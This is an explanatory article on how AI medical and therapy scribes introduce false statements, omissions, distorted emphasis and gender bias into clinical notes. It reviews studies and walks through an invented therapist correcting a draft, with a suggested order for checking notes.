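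Other errors are obvious to anyone who has the patient's record open. In one consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another, the patient gave his name as John Smith, and the note described him as a 32-year-old woman. Therapists may see this kind of error too. According to ClearHealthCosts, Maelisa McCaffrey, a psychologist who trains therapists in documentation, reviewed Upheal and said it recorded names incorrectly and mentioned a pregnancy that hadn't come up in the session.

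Medication errors are less obvious than a wrong name but can be far more dangerous. One note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. A clinician could catch both errors by checking the notes against an up-to-date medication or allergy list.

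Some scribes can now read the patient's record. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe using one at a hospital in Amsterdam. If a patient mentions a "diuretic", the software can find the prescription, furosemide 20 mg once daily, and add it to the note. This should prevent some errors, but it also makes the record less useful for checking the draft. If Tom had stopped taking sertraline and the software copied "sertraline 50 mg daily" from an old note, the draft would match the record and both would be wrong. Fox and colleagues did not test what scribes do when the record and the conversation conflict.

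Clinicians can catch many false statements only by remembering the session. One clinician said that an ECG still had to be arranged with reception, and the note recorded it as performed. Another offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. A third asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that explanation as advice given that day. Memory is also the only check on the retracted thumb splint, except in the drafts whose own plan contradicted it.

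The equivalent error in a therapy note could be serious. Suppose Ruth tells Tom that next time they might write a safety plan, a list of steps for him to take if suicidal thoughts return. If the draft reads "safety plan completed", the sentence would look ordinary and nothing else in the note would contradict it. A colleague who took over Tom's care would believe he had a plan. Ruth is the only person likely to catch the mistake, and she has to catch it before she signs.

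### Why a plausible detail may pass

Fox and colleagues expect clinicians to miss invented details that look plausible. One patient said the pain had started yesterday, but the note put its onset at "mid-morning on August 9, 2026". A precise date suggests a careful writer, so a reader scanning for oddities has no reason to stop there. They say they inferred this from the form of the errors and didn't measure what clinicians catch.

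The inference is reasonable and probably applies to therapy. One note in the study reported disturbed sleep that the patient had never mentioned. If Tom's draft said "reports poor sleep", Ruth could easily approve it, because most people sleep badly after a parent's death and he may well have mentioned it in an earlier session. To catch the error, she would need to remember that he didn't say it in this session, which is much harder than remembering that he has never disclosed sexual abuse.

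Clinicians do notice some invented details that would look normal in a medical note, however. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of a scribe in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, and a fifth of those said they were frequent. The inventions included smoking status, living arrangements, weight and blood pressure. Like the GP survey, this one counts only the errors that staff spotted.

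Strange errors can get through as well. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports that a patient who had agreed to AI transcription found a false claim in a medical letter that she had taken the mushrooms. If anyone checked the letter before it went out, they missed the claim. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, the national body that represents patients, found scribes making both kinds of error. Frederic Reamer, a professor emeritus of social work who testifies as an expert witness, told ClearHealthCosts that practitioners had admitted to him that they'd missed errors. He expects lawyers to find such errors in subpoenaed notes and use them against the therapists who signed.

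Meijer and de Jong suggest that readers easily miss an AI scribe's mistakes because they don't expect them. Senior doctors get used to the mistakes junior doctors make, and Meijer and de Jong say specialists tend to sign junior colleagues' notes after a quick scan. They found this habit unsafe with AI-generated drafts. One of their drafts included "Advice: continue chemotherapy", although the patient had only described past cancer treatment to a cardiologist. They also found that the drafted histories were often long, dense blocks of text, which are hard to scan. They were describing their own experience and did not count errors.

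The same article reports that the software misheard nebivolol, a heart drug, and wrote the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". A cardiologist would probably notice the mistake, but in a therapy note the phrase would look like a loss of pleasure, a common symptom of depression, and a therapist might leave it in.

An error's plausibility probably affects whether a reader catches it, but other factors do too. Fox and colleagues propose testing this by giving clinicians these notes to review at a realistic speed and counting what they correct. The clinicians would presumably need to have held the consultations themselves, so that they could check the notes against their memory.

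An invented detail that the clinician misses isn't always harmful. The AI models that checked the errors rated only 2 of the 44 findings about invented dates as highly important, although a separate clinical grading classed 12 as critical. It rarely matters whether a sore throat began on the 8th or the 9th, but it would matter if Ruth's draft gave last Tuesday as the date of Tom's suicidal thought when he hadn't mentioned a date.

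### An order for reading the draft

If false statements can look normal, the clinician needs to ask specific questions about a draft rather than wait for something to look odd. Fox and colleagues recommend close attention to medication and allergies, examination findings, the patient's identity, and plans written as if they had already happened. They also suggest checking that the note includes the diagnosis the clinician gave aloud, to catch an omission. The checks below adapt their advice to therapy. They start with the kinds of statement that the Alma therapists complained about, because those could do a client the most harm.

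1. Find every statement about suicide, self-harm, abuse, violence or substance use. Did the client say it, and does it describe the present or the past?
2. Work out whom each sentence is about, especially if it has no subject.
3. Compare names, medication and diagnoses with the record. If the scribe can read the record, check them against memory as well.
4. Look at everything that the therapist supposedly saw or did. Did she see it, and did she do it in this session?
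5. Go through the plan. Did the client agree to each item, or did someone only suggest it?
6. Be suspicious of any date, number or quotation that is more exact than people usually are in conversation.

The clinician should then read the whole note from the top, since a false statement can turn up anywhere. Nobody has tested whether this order raises the catch rate. The case for it is that people read most carefully at the start, so it makes sense to begin with the statements that matter most. It would help most on a long draft. Ruth's is only five lines:

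> Client reports work stress after a conflict with his foreman, and continued grief over his mother's death. Drinks a bottle of wine most nights. Reports suicidal thoughts. Calm and cooperative throughout. Plan: daily thought record; client to listen to hospital voicemail with his sister.

She starts with "Reports suicidal thoughts", which looks accurate on a quick read because Tom did report one. When she checks whether it describes the present, she remembers "Once, in April" and "Not since". Without the date, another clinician could think Tom is at risk now, so she changes it to "Reports one suicidal thought in April, none since."

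The line about wine also comes up in the first step, because it concerns substance use, and Ruth resolves it in the second. "Drinks a bottle of wine most nights" has no subject, so a reader will assume it means Tom. Ruth remembers that he was talking about his brother, so she deletes the line from the progress note and writes a few words about the brother in her private notes. One of the Alma therapists similarly complained that a note broke the principle of recording only the minimum necessary. If Ruth weren't sure whom Tom meant, she could check the form he filled in before his first session. If it said he rarely drinks, that wouldn't prove the draft wrong, because people can start drinking after a death, but it would give her a reason to ask him.

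The third step turns up nothing, because the draft mentions no medication or diagnosis and names no one. At the fourth, she reads "Calm and cooperative throughout" and asks herself whether she saw that. Tom was cooperative, but he cried when he mentioned the voicemail and then fell silent for most of a minute. She writes "Tearful when discussing hospital voicemail" instead.

The plan has two items. Tom did agree to listen to the voicemail with his sister. The thought record was Ruth's suggestion, and she dropped it when he winced, so she deletes it. If she left it in, she might open the next session by asking for homework that he never agreed to do. The sixth step has nothing left to check, because the only date in the note is the one she added. The note now reads:

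> Client reports work stress following a conflict with his foreman, and continued grief over his mother's death. Reports one suicidal thought in April, none since. Tearful when discussing hospital voicemail. Plan: client to listen to hospital voicemail with his sister.

Ruth has corrected four of the draft's six faults, and every sentence in the note is now true. The note still opens with the foreman and doesn't mention that Tom missed three doses of sertraline.

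## Finding what the note leaves out

Ruth has checked every sentence in Tom's note, and all of them are true. She still hasn't noticed that the note omits the three missed doses of sertraline, and she could reread it many times without noticing, because no sentence mentions medication. She could question the line about the wine because it was in the note. To find an omission, she has to compare the note with a reference record that contains the missing fact, and when a therapist signs a note, that record is usually her memory.

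A few omissions leave a gap that a reader can see. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one scribe recorded plans without the diagnosis the clinician had given aloud. Another note included a prescription but no allergy status, although the clinician had asked about allergies and the patient had answered. Doctors expect a reason for a plan and an allergy status near a prescription, so they have some chance of noticing when either is missing. Ruth's note has no medication list, so nothing in it looks incomplete.

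### What a note should leave out

A good note leaves out most of the session. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, studied 45 inpatient rehabilitation sessions and the notes written by the treating occupational, physical and speech therapists. The sessions averaged 2,189 words and the notes 163, so the notes were about one-thirteenth as long.

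A missing fact is therefore an omission only if it mattered. Ruth is right to leave out the foreman's exact words, and she has moved the brother's drinking to her private notes. But the note should include Tom's missed doses of sertraline. If his mood gets worse in July, his doctor may consider a higher dose, and should know that he wasn't taking all of the current one in June.

Researchers define omissions differently. In the pilot at Davis, an omission was anything missing from the note that the physician would have included. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted only clinically relevant content and called an omission "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In their companion paper on automated checking, Fox and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which the note should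 include the facts established in the conversation. They acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately fail this standard.

Judgements of importance also vary a lot between judges. When Fox and colleagues asked two AI models to grade how much the same details mattered, the models agreed barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, working from a written rubric, reached 0.66. The two runs also graded different details, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement, but it probably helps to decide in advance what a note must contain. For a therapist, a workable test is whether a colleague who took over the case would act differently if they knew the fact, as they clearly would with the missed doses.

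### How often drafts leave something out

Published omission rates run from about 3% to over 80%, mostly because researchers divide by different things.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro (2025) tested two commercial scribes on scripts based on recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's lines and researchers read the patient's. The residents then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors. Omissions made up 55 of the 66 errors in one product's drafts (83%) and 33 of the 61 in the other's (54%).

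These are shares of errors, so a product can lower its omission share by making more errors of other kinds. The second product did omit less, at 1.5 omissions per draft compared with 2.5 for the first. But it also produced 15 instances of irrelevant or misplaced text, compared with the first product's four, which lowered its omission share further.

Asgari and colleagues measured omissions by counting sentences. Fifty doctors compared 450 AI-generated notes with the transcripts of British primary care consultations in which actors played the patients. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The notes omitted 1,712 of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences (3.45%). The team was testing its own note-writing software, and Fox and colleagues describe the study as vendor-affiliated.

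The 3.45% omission rate looks small because its denominator includes every greeting and "mm-hm" in the consultation. The 450 notes had 1,712 omissions, an average of 3.8 omitted sentences per note. Of these, 286 were major, or roughly two for every three notes.

The study counted 1,712 omissions and 191 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one. Among major errors, the ratio was 286 to 84. The reported rates make omissions look only a little over twice as common because the rates have different denominators. The hallucination rate of 1.47% is a share of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which had nearly four times as many. Hossain and colleagues set the two rates side by side as if both came from the same 13,000 or so sentences. The counts aren't perfectly comparable either, since a single dropped fact may take up several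 sentences of conversation.

The notes came from 18 versions of the software's instructions and workflow, with 25 notes for each, and the number of omissions varied widely between versions. One revision cut major omissions from 24 to 10. Its instructions included a requirement to record every important negative, such as the absence of a fever. Tom's "not since" would count as one. Another version, which first broke the transcript into a list of facts, raised major omissions from 24 to 47.

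In the audit by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up 143 of the 618 verified findings (23.1%), far below both shares that Biro found. The audit's strict standard explains much of this difference, because it's easier to argue that a fact didn't need to be in the note than to argue that a wrong dose is right. The AI reviewers accepted 6.1% of the proposed omissions and 24.6% of the proposed fabrications. If they had accepted omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the reviewers had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a clinician reading the relevant section might not see it.

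Diagnoses that were spoken but left out of the note account for 53 findings, or about 32 distinct errors, in 22 consultations. All came from one product and occurred in both of its note formats, so the cause is probably how that product builds a note. Checking each draft for the diagnosis is much easier than checking for any omission at all, but someone must first discover that the product tends to leave diagnoses out.

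The figures from rehabilitation may be the most relevant to therapy, because the sessions were long and the notes short. Hossain and colleagues broke the therapists' notes into 862 separate claims and had five AI models judge whether the transcript supported each one. The transcript supported 387 of them, by majority vote of the models. The researchers then looked for those 387 claims in drafts written by three AI models. The best model's drafts included 64.1% of them, so they left out more than a third of the supported claims that therapists had thought worth recording. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the study tested research set-ups rather than commercial scribes and AI models did all the judging.

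| Study | Omissions counted as a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biro, first product | Errors that residents found | 55 of 66 (83%) |
| Biro, second product | Errors that residents found | 33 of 61 (54%) |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in the transcripts | 1,712 of 49,590 (3.45%) |
| Fox and colleagues | Verified findings | 143 of 618 (23.1%) |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes | 87 of 565 (15.4%) |
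| Taylor and colleagues | Drafts | 64 of 356 (18.0%) |
| Hossain and colleagues, best of three models | Therapists' claims that the transcript supported | About 36% of 387 |

The share of notes with an omission is the most useful of these measures for a clinician about to sign, because it estimates the chance that her draft has one. Both studies that report this share give a figure between 15% and 18%, and there are reasons to think both figures are too low.

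### Whether omissions are harder to catch

Many researchers expect reviewers to miss omissions more often than false statements. Biro argues that a reader can recognise a wrong statement on sight but must recall a missing one unprompted, which will be harder after she has seen several more patients. *For the record* makes a similar point. Hossain and colleagues add automation bias to the argument. A reviewer inclined to trust the draft may still stop at a sentence that looks wrong, but a missing fact gives her no reason to stop.

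This argument is plausible, and the difference between recognising and recalling is familiar from everyday life, but Biro and Hossain and colleagues didn't test it.

In the most direct comparison, a simulation with errors planted in replies to patients' messages, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. This doesn't support the idea that omissions are harder for reviewers to catch. Fox and colleagues, who found that AI checkers are much worse at detecting omissions than false statements, take this as a sign that human reviewers don't share the weakness, though they call the comparison only indicative.

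Even that may be too generous, because the simulation included only four faulty drafts. If two had omissions and two had false statements, each catch rate would depend on two examples. One obvious omission and one well-hidden false statement would be enough to conceal a real difference. Using twenty physicians doesn't solve this, since they all read the same four drafts.

The physicians could also reread the patient's message. The argument about recall concerns reviewers like Ruth, who don't have the source in front of them, so it could hold for her even if the physicians in the simulation caught both kinds of error equally well.

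However, a comparison of two studies hints that omissions become harder to notice as memory fades. The residents in Biro's study had just read the whole conversation aloud, and 88 of the 127 errors they found were omissions (69%). The Davis physicians typically assessed their drafts hours after the visit, and 64 of the 142 problems they reported were omissions (45%). This evidence is weak because the two studies tested different products and the Davis survey counted a draft with several omissions only once.

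A fair test would compare omitting a fact with misstating it. Therapists would conduct sessions in which a client reports missing doses of sertraline. Some would then get a draft note that left out the missed doses, and others a draft that said "taking sertraline daily". Half would review the draft that evening and half at the end of the week. Omissions are probably harder to catch when the reviewer relies on memory, and more so as the days pass, but nobody yet knows by how much.

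The answer affects how a therapist should review a note more than whether she should worry about errors. If she catches only a third of the false statements and a third of the omissions, she misses most of both. Rereading the note more slowly might reveal another false statement, but it won't reveal an omission unless she also thinks back to the session.

### Memory as the reference record

Therapists have reasons to rely on memory. Freud advised against taking notes during a session because he thought the gain in precision didn't justify the loss of attention to the patient. *Learning from tinnitus patients' narratives*, a case study that describes this advice, adds that recording isn't neutral for a suffering patient, who must be able to trust the therapist. The therapist in that case chose not to record the sessions and wrote notes after each one.

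Covner compared therapists' notes with recordings of the sessions in the 1940s, and *The fate of the clinical interview* (Muslin, Thurnblad and Meschel, 1981) returned to the comparison. Both studies predate AI scribes, so they concern how well clinicians can report a session unaided, which is a different task from checking someone else's draft.

Related evidence comes from interviews with child witnesses, where mistakes in the notes can affect a court case. *Just to Jog My Memory*, a study of how forensic interviewers take notes, cites a comparison of handwritten notes with audio recordings for 20 interviews about alleged sexual abuse. The notes misrepresented what the children had said and often attached an answer to the wrong question. A therapist relying on memory alone would probably recall exact wording no better, but she doesn't usually need it. Remembering that Tom had missed some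 tablets would be enough to find the omission. The same paper cites research in which interviewers who were taught note-taking strategies wrote more complete and accurate notes, so good note-taking is partly a skill people can learn.

Notes that clinicians write themselves have gaps too. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 such notes from two public research collections with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. Of the 1,030 discrepancies of all grades in the British notes, 574 were missing facts. Clinicians surely chose to leave out some of those facts. Asgari and colleagues cite a lower estimate of at least one error and four omissions in an average human-written note. Their software's notes had a similar number of omissions, at 3.8 sentences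 per note.

So Ruth would probably leave things out even if she wrote Tom's note from scratch. But she would choose what to include herself, and she would have to think back over the session to do it. In his KevinMD article, the psychiatry professor Arthur Lazarus argues that this is part of the purpose of a therapy note. Writing it makes the therapist ask what was important, what changed and what remained unresolved. When software writes the draft, the therapist only edits it and may never ask those questions.

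Lazarus imagines a patient who spends most of a session on one memory. After visiting his mother in a nursing home, the man sat in his car for nearly 20 minutes, unable to start the engine, wondering when he had become the parent and she the child. An AI-generated note might say that the patient "reports situational sadness related to family stressors". That summary is true, but it leaves out the memory, and six months later the therapist may not be able to recover it.

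Lazarus's article is an opinion piece and gives no data, but his argument fits the distinction between recognition and recall. A therapist facing a blank page has to search her memory of the whole session, whereas a draft reminds her mainly of what it already contains. If that is right, reading the draft makes her memory a worse record to check it against. But a draft could also prompt memories of what it omits, since a line about the foreman might remind Ruth of what Tom said next. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the draft leaves out.

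Fortunately, Ruth spent two minutes on her private notes before she opened the draft:

> Mum, voicemail. Cried, then long silence. Sertraline: missed 3. Suicidal thought once, April, none since. Brother drinking. Winced at thought record, dropped it. Will play voicemail with sister.

She compares this list with the draft item by item. The missed sertraline doses are the only item that belongs in the progress note but isn't in the draft, so she adds "Reports missing three doses of sertraline this week." The list helped her catch this omission only because she still remembered the missed doses when she wrote it. She has now corrected five of the six faults.

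### What the clinician or the microphone never received

A clinician can't remember a fact that never reached her, such as one an interpreter left out. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues wrote five clinical scenes in English and Spanish with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted the scenes, and two AI scribes drafted notes from the recordings. Eleven of the 20 errors (55%) ended up in one scribe's notes and 12 (60%) in the other's.

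Mistakes in interpreting what the patient said were the most likely to appear in the draft notes. One scribe reproduced eight of these ten mistakes and the other reproduced all ten. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting the clinician, the first scribe reproduced three and the second reproduced two. In one scene, the patient described poor hearing and a ringing in the right ear, but the interpreter mentioned only the ringing. One draft then recorded "no other hearing problems", which a clinician who speaks no Spanish would have little reason to question.

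A clinician's memory can even support an error in the note. In another scene, the clinician asked about black stools (a possible sign of internal bleeding) or bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the blood, the patient said no, and both drafts recorded that the patient denied both symptoms. A real clinician would remember asking about both and hearing "no", so she would sign the note with confidence. Rabotin and colleagues point out that such cases could count as the scribe's invention. Without them, the rates fall to 45% and 55%.

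A note can also include something the clinician never heard. When a caregiver said that a child coughed at night and wheezed, the interpreter left out the wheezing, but one AI scribe picked it up from the Spanish and put it in the note. A clinician who had heard only the interpreter might mistake this correct detail for a hallucination and delete it, leaving the note incomplete. Someone who understands Spanish would have to listen to the recording to check.

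The study is small, covers one pair of languages, and tested the products as they were in August 2025, so the percentages could easily differ for other interpreters and other scribes. It still shows that a note can be wrong even when it matches the clinician's memory perfectly.

The clinician hears other facts that the scribe doesn't, as when speech recognition misses Tom's "Not since". The scoping review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* found that speech recognition in psychiatric settings missed about one in five depression-related terms and made even more errors in statements about self-harm. The review also found that speech recognition often dropped brief answers such as "don't know". Reading the transcript won't reveal these omissions.

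A transcript omits silence and movement, like Tom's long pause and his wince, unless someone describes them aloud. In the rehabilitation sessions, the AI models judged by majority vote that the transcript didn't support 475 of the therapists' 862 claims. The therapists had watched how a patient walked, or measured how far, but neither they nor the patient had said it aloud. All five models agreed on only 225 of the 475, so the true share of unsupported claims may be well below half.

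A camera could capture some of this. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), ten pharmacists wore camera glasses while they took simulated medication histories with the medicine packets in view. The researchers ran 100 of the recordings through the same AI model twice, once with the video and once with sound only. Across 2,160 items of information, the sound-only version had 358 omissions and the video version had ten. Most of the improvement came from reading the packets. For example, the strength and form of each medicine were correct 97% of the time with video and 28% without.

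These results probably exaggerate what video adds. The researchers refined the model's instructions using video recordings, and acknowledge that doing the same with audio might have improved the sound-only results. Every simulated patient also had their packets to hand, which real patients often don't. And reading a label is much simpler than judging whether a client who has gone quiet is grieving, bored or thinking. A therapist would also have to ask clients for permission to film them, including when they cry, and some would refuse or hold back.

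Therapists may find the pharmacists' form easier to adopt than the camera. The form had a place for each item, and Menz and colleagues counted an omission when the software marked an item as missing although it was in the recording. The pharmacist could therefore see which items to look for. A therapy template with a fixed line for medication could likewise show Ruth what to check. If her draft had said "Medication: not discussed", she could have questioned that false statement and might have remembered the three tablets even without her private notes.

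## Judging emphasis and clinical labels

Ruth has one fault left to fix in Tom's note, which opens with the foreman and puts Tom's mother second. She has checked that every sentence is true and that nothing important is missing, but neither check covers the order. Her private notes begin "Mum, voicemail", so she moves the part about grief to the start.

That was easy to settle because Tom spent seven times as long on his mother as on the foreman. When a session is more evenly divided, two very different notes can both be defensible.

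### Two true notes of one session

Ruth's next client, also invented, is Helen, a 44-year-old school secretary. Her husband lost his job at a printing firm in April. They have missed a rent payment, which the landlord wants by the end of June. Helen sleeps about four hours a night, checks her bank balance ten times a day and feels her heart race when the phone rings. "I've always been a worrier," she says, "but not like this." Ruth tells her it might be the start of an anxiety disorder, or what most people would feel after two months on half their income. They agree that Helen will phone a debt adviser by Friday and check the balance no more than twice a day.

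An AI scribe might draft this:

> Client's husband lost his job in April. The family has missed a rent payment, and the landlord has set a deadline of the end of June. Client is worried about money and sleeping badly. Plan: client to phone a debt adviser by Friday.

Or it might draft this:

> Client reports frequent worry, sleep of about four hours a night, a racing heart when the phone rings, and repeated checking of her bank balance. Says she has always been a worrier. Husband out of work since April. Plan: client to check balance no more than twice a day.

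Every sentence in both notes is true. Suppose Ruth is ill two weeks later and a colleague, Daniel, sees Helen instead. If he has read the first note, he asks about the landlord and the debt adviser. If Helen tells him her husband has found work, he might reasonably suggest that she no longer needs therapy, because he doesn't know that she was a worrier long before April.

If Daniel has read the second note, he asks about the checking, gives Helen an anxiety questionnaire and perhaps suggests that she talk to her doctor about medication. He has no reason to ask about the rent. He might congratulate her on going a week without looking at her account, although the landlord's deadline is only days away.

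Each note also leaves something out, so altered emphasis overlaps with omission. Adding the missing facts would solve only part of the problem, because a complete note would still have to open with either the job or the anxiety, and Daniel would probably take whichever came first as the reason for the therapy. Ruth can judge which opening is fairer because she was in the session, but checking the note sentence by sentence won't tell her. She has to think about what a stranger would do after reading it.

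### How a draft changes the picture

Length affects a reader's impression as much as order does. A draft could put Tom's grief first but cover it in four words, then spend three sentences on the foreman. A scribe might do this because an argument at work has events to report, while a minute's silence contains no words to transcribe.

The heading above a statement can also change its meaning. If "always been a worrier" appears under what the client reports, it is Helen's passing description of herself. Under "assessment", the same words look like Ruth's professional opinion that the anxiety is long-standing.

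Clinical terms have a similar effect. A draft might turn Helen's racing heart into "panic symptoms" and her reluctance to answer the phone into "avoidance". Therapists use these words too, often with good reason, because they are short and colleagues understand them. But the words are also associated with particular treatments. A reader who sees "avoidance" may plan to have Helen face the calls she dreads, although some of them could be from a landlord she can't pay.

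A draft can also drop a clinician's uncertainty. Ruth said that Helen's worry might be the start of an anxiety disorder, and a draft could record "generalised anxiety disorder". The usual criteria for that diagnosis require at least six months of symptoms, but Helen has described two months of worry at this level. If Ruth signs the note, the label becomes her diagnosis, and later notes may repeat it.

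Medical notes can also turn tentative statements into definite ones. In the companion paper on automated checking, Fox and colleagues give an example from a note written by a clinician, not an AI scribe, in which "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) became a definite diagnosis. In their audit of scribes, 46 findings involved planned tests recorded as done or options recorded as prescriptions, and 44 of these received the most severe clinical grade.

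Softening a warning about symptoms that need immediate help is particularly dangerous. Fox and colleagues found ten cases, from four consultations and across all three products, in which the note reduced such a warning to routine follow-up. In one, the clinician said that sudden weight gain would require urgent contact, but the note listed it under the instruction to book an ordinary appointment. A therapy note could contain the same error. Suppose Ruth had told Tom to phone a crisis line the same day if his suicidal thoughts came back, but the plan read "review any suicidal thoughts at next session". The plan would sound responsible, and a colleague who read it might tell Tom to wait a week.

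### Errors in rewritten psychiatric notes

The closest evidence from mental health care is a German study, *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (2026). Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues translated 63 outpatient notes by 19 psychiatrists into English and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them for patients. They told the model to use empathetic, easy language and to include only information and judgements that the original stated. Three psychiatrists then compared the rewritten notes with the originals.

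The model in the study turned a short written note from clinical into everyday language, whereas a scribe works from a conversation and often turns everyday language into clinical language. But both tasks reword what someone said about a patient's mental state, and the study shows how easily the meaning can change.

In one original note, a patient no longer had the urge to punish herself and was no longer taking paracetamol, a painkiller that damages the liver in overdose. The psychiatrists understood this to mean that she had stopped using the drug to harm herself. The rewritten note kept the fact about paracetamol accurate, but its smoother sentences made it seem that she had stopped taking a prescribed medicine. A sign of recovery therefore looked like a problem with treatment.

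In another note, "No suicidality" became a statement that the patient did not express any suicidal thoughts. Suicidality also covers intentions and behaviour, so a later reader can't tell from the rewritten version whether the psychiatrist ruled out a plan or a recent attempt. Elsewhere, "forgot appointment, apologizes" became a statement that the patient expressed regret, which suggests a feeling that the psychiatrist hadn't recorded.

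All three psychiatrists also counted the errors in 20 randomly chosen notes. They found 134, or 6.7 per note.

| Type of error | Errors, of 134 | Notes affected, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation added | 55 | 19 |
| Emotion added or exaggerated | 13 | 7 |
| Psychiatric term misinterpreted | 14 | 12 |
| Psychological symptom misinterpreted | 15 | 9 |
| Action or quality attributed to the wrong person | 10 | 8 |
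| Abbreviation or medical term misread | 12 | 10 |
| Meaning changed by sentence structure | 15 | 11 |

More than half of the errors were added speculation or emotion. A typical speculation was that a doctor's holiday "may impact" the patient's care. The rewritten notes averaged 39% more words than the originals, and some of the extra length came from material like this. The psychiatrists found no omissions, probably in part because the model was instructed to preserve everything.

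These counts are weak evidence about current scribes. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues expect newer models to do better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Asking the model for empathy may have produced some of the added emotion. The original notes were also full of shorthand that only a colleague would understand. In one, the model turned "n3", a package size, into an instruction to take an antidepressant three times a day. The study didn't test sign-off either, because the psychiatrists had both versions in front of them, while a therapist reviewing a scribe's draft has no original note to compare it with.

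### Why reviewers disagree about emphasis

The three psychiatrists often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, just below the usual minimum of 0.67. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a similar scale.

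Strict audits exclude most errors of emphasis because these are especially open to argument. Someone can usually defend a choice of heading, for example, but not a wrong dose. Fox and colleagues' AI reviewers accepted 37 of 115 proposed errors in doses and other measured values (32.2%), but only 46 of 887 complaints about text under the wrong heading (5.2%) and 25 of 552 about plans or possibilities written as done or definite (4.5%).

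In the lenient re-review of a sample, the acceptance rate for misplaced text rose from 4.3% to 88.5%. So although roughly a third of notes were found to contain an error, the rest did not necessarily have the right emphasis.

The therapist's own reading is therefore the main safeguard against altered emphasis in a single note. She is well placed to catch it because no one else knows that Tom's voice changed when he mentioned the voicemail. But some slants are visible only across multiple notes, and her knowledge of the session is little help in detecting them.

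### Bias between groups of notes

Suppose an AI scribe describes a woman's insomnia as "some difficulty sleeping". Her therapist might prefer a stronger phrase but let it stand. Now suppose the same scribe tends to write "severe insomnia" for men who describe their nights in the same way. Each note is defensible, but women's problems look milder than men's. A clinician who reads one note at a time can't see this bias, because it only shows when women's notes are compared with men's.

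Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this by changing only the person's gender. The texts were social workers' descriptions of older people's care needs, each 200 to 500 words long, taken from a London council's records written between 2010 and 2020. Llama 3, an AI model, produced a second version of each text with the gender reversed. Rickman removed cases where the swap would make no sense, such as a history of mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length, which left 617 pairs.

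Four models then summarised both versions at six different maximum lengths, which made 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, dated from 2024, and the other two, BART and T5, from 2019. The test rests on a standard called counterfactual fairness, which in this case means that:

P(summary | record, man) = P(summary | record, woman)

For the same record, any given summary should be equally likely whether the person is a man or a woman. The two summaries in a pair can still differ, because these models choose their words partly at random. This is another reason why a single note is weak evidence. Rickman looked for differences that persisted across hundreds of pairs.

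Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women in the themes or words it used, but Gemma did. Gemma used 8% more mental health terms for men than for women (3,623 against 3,351) and 5% more physical health terms. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one summary, it described a man as having a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility, but it described a woman with the same record as "independent" despite her limitations. In another pair, it listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but summarised the woman's as "health complications".

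A reviewer with only the woman's summary would probably accept "health complications", because it is true. Gemma's bias came mainly from leaving things out or wording them vaguely, and very little from making things up. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, out of about 1.6 million opportunities, in which a summary included a term that wasn't in the original. A reviewer who carefully checked only for false diagnoses would have approved nearly all of these summaries.

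Tools for measuring bias can be biased themselves. Rickman planned to use three programs that score how positive or negative a text is, but one gave different scores to the original records when only the gender changed, so he dropped it.

Rickman argues that vaguer summaries could lead councils to give women less care, but he didn't test whether they affect decisions. The results may not carry over to mental health services, and they concern one early version of Gemma. Google responded that Gemma was by then in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. The contrast with Llama 3 will probably stay relevant longer than either model's score. The two models were the same age and similar in size but behaved very differently, so a buyer can't assume one scribe is fair because another is.

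Given these results, it isn't reassuring that the physicians at Davis reported bias in only 1.1% of drafts. Each physician judged individual notes and could report only bias visible in a single note, such as a disparaging word, so Gemma's pattern would have produced hardly any reports. Fox and colleagues didn't search for biased or stigmatising language, and they point out that its frequency is therefore unmeasured rather than zero.

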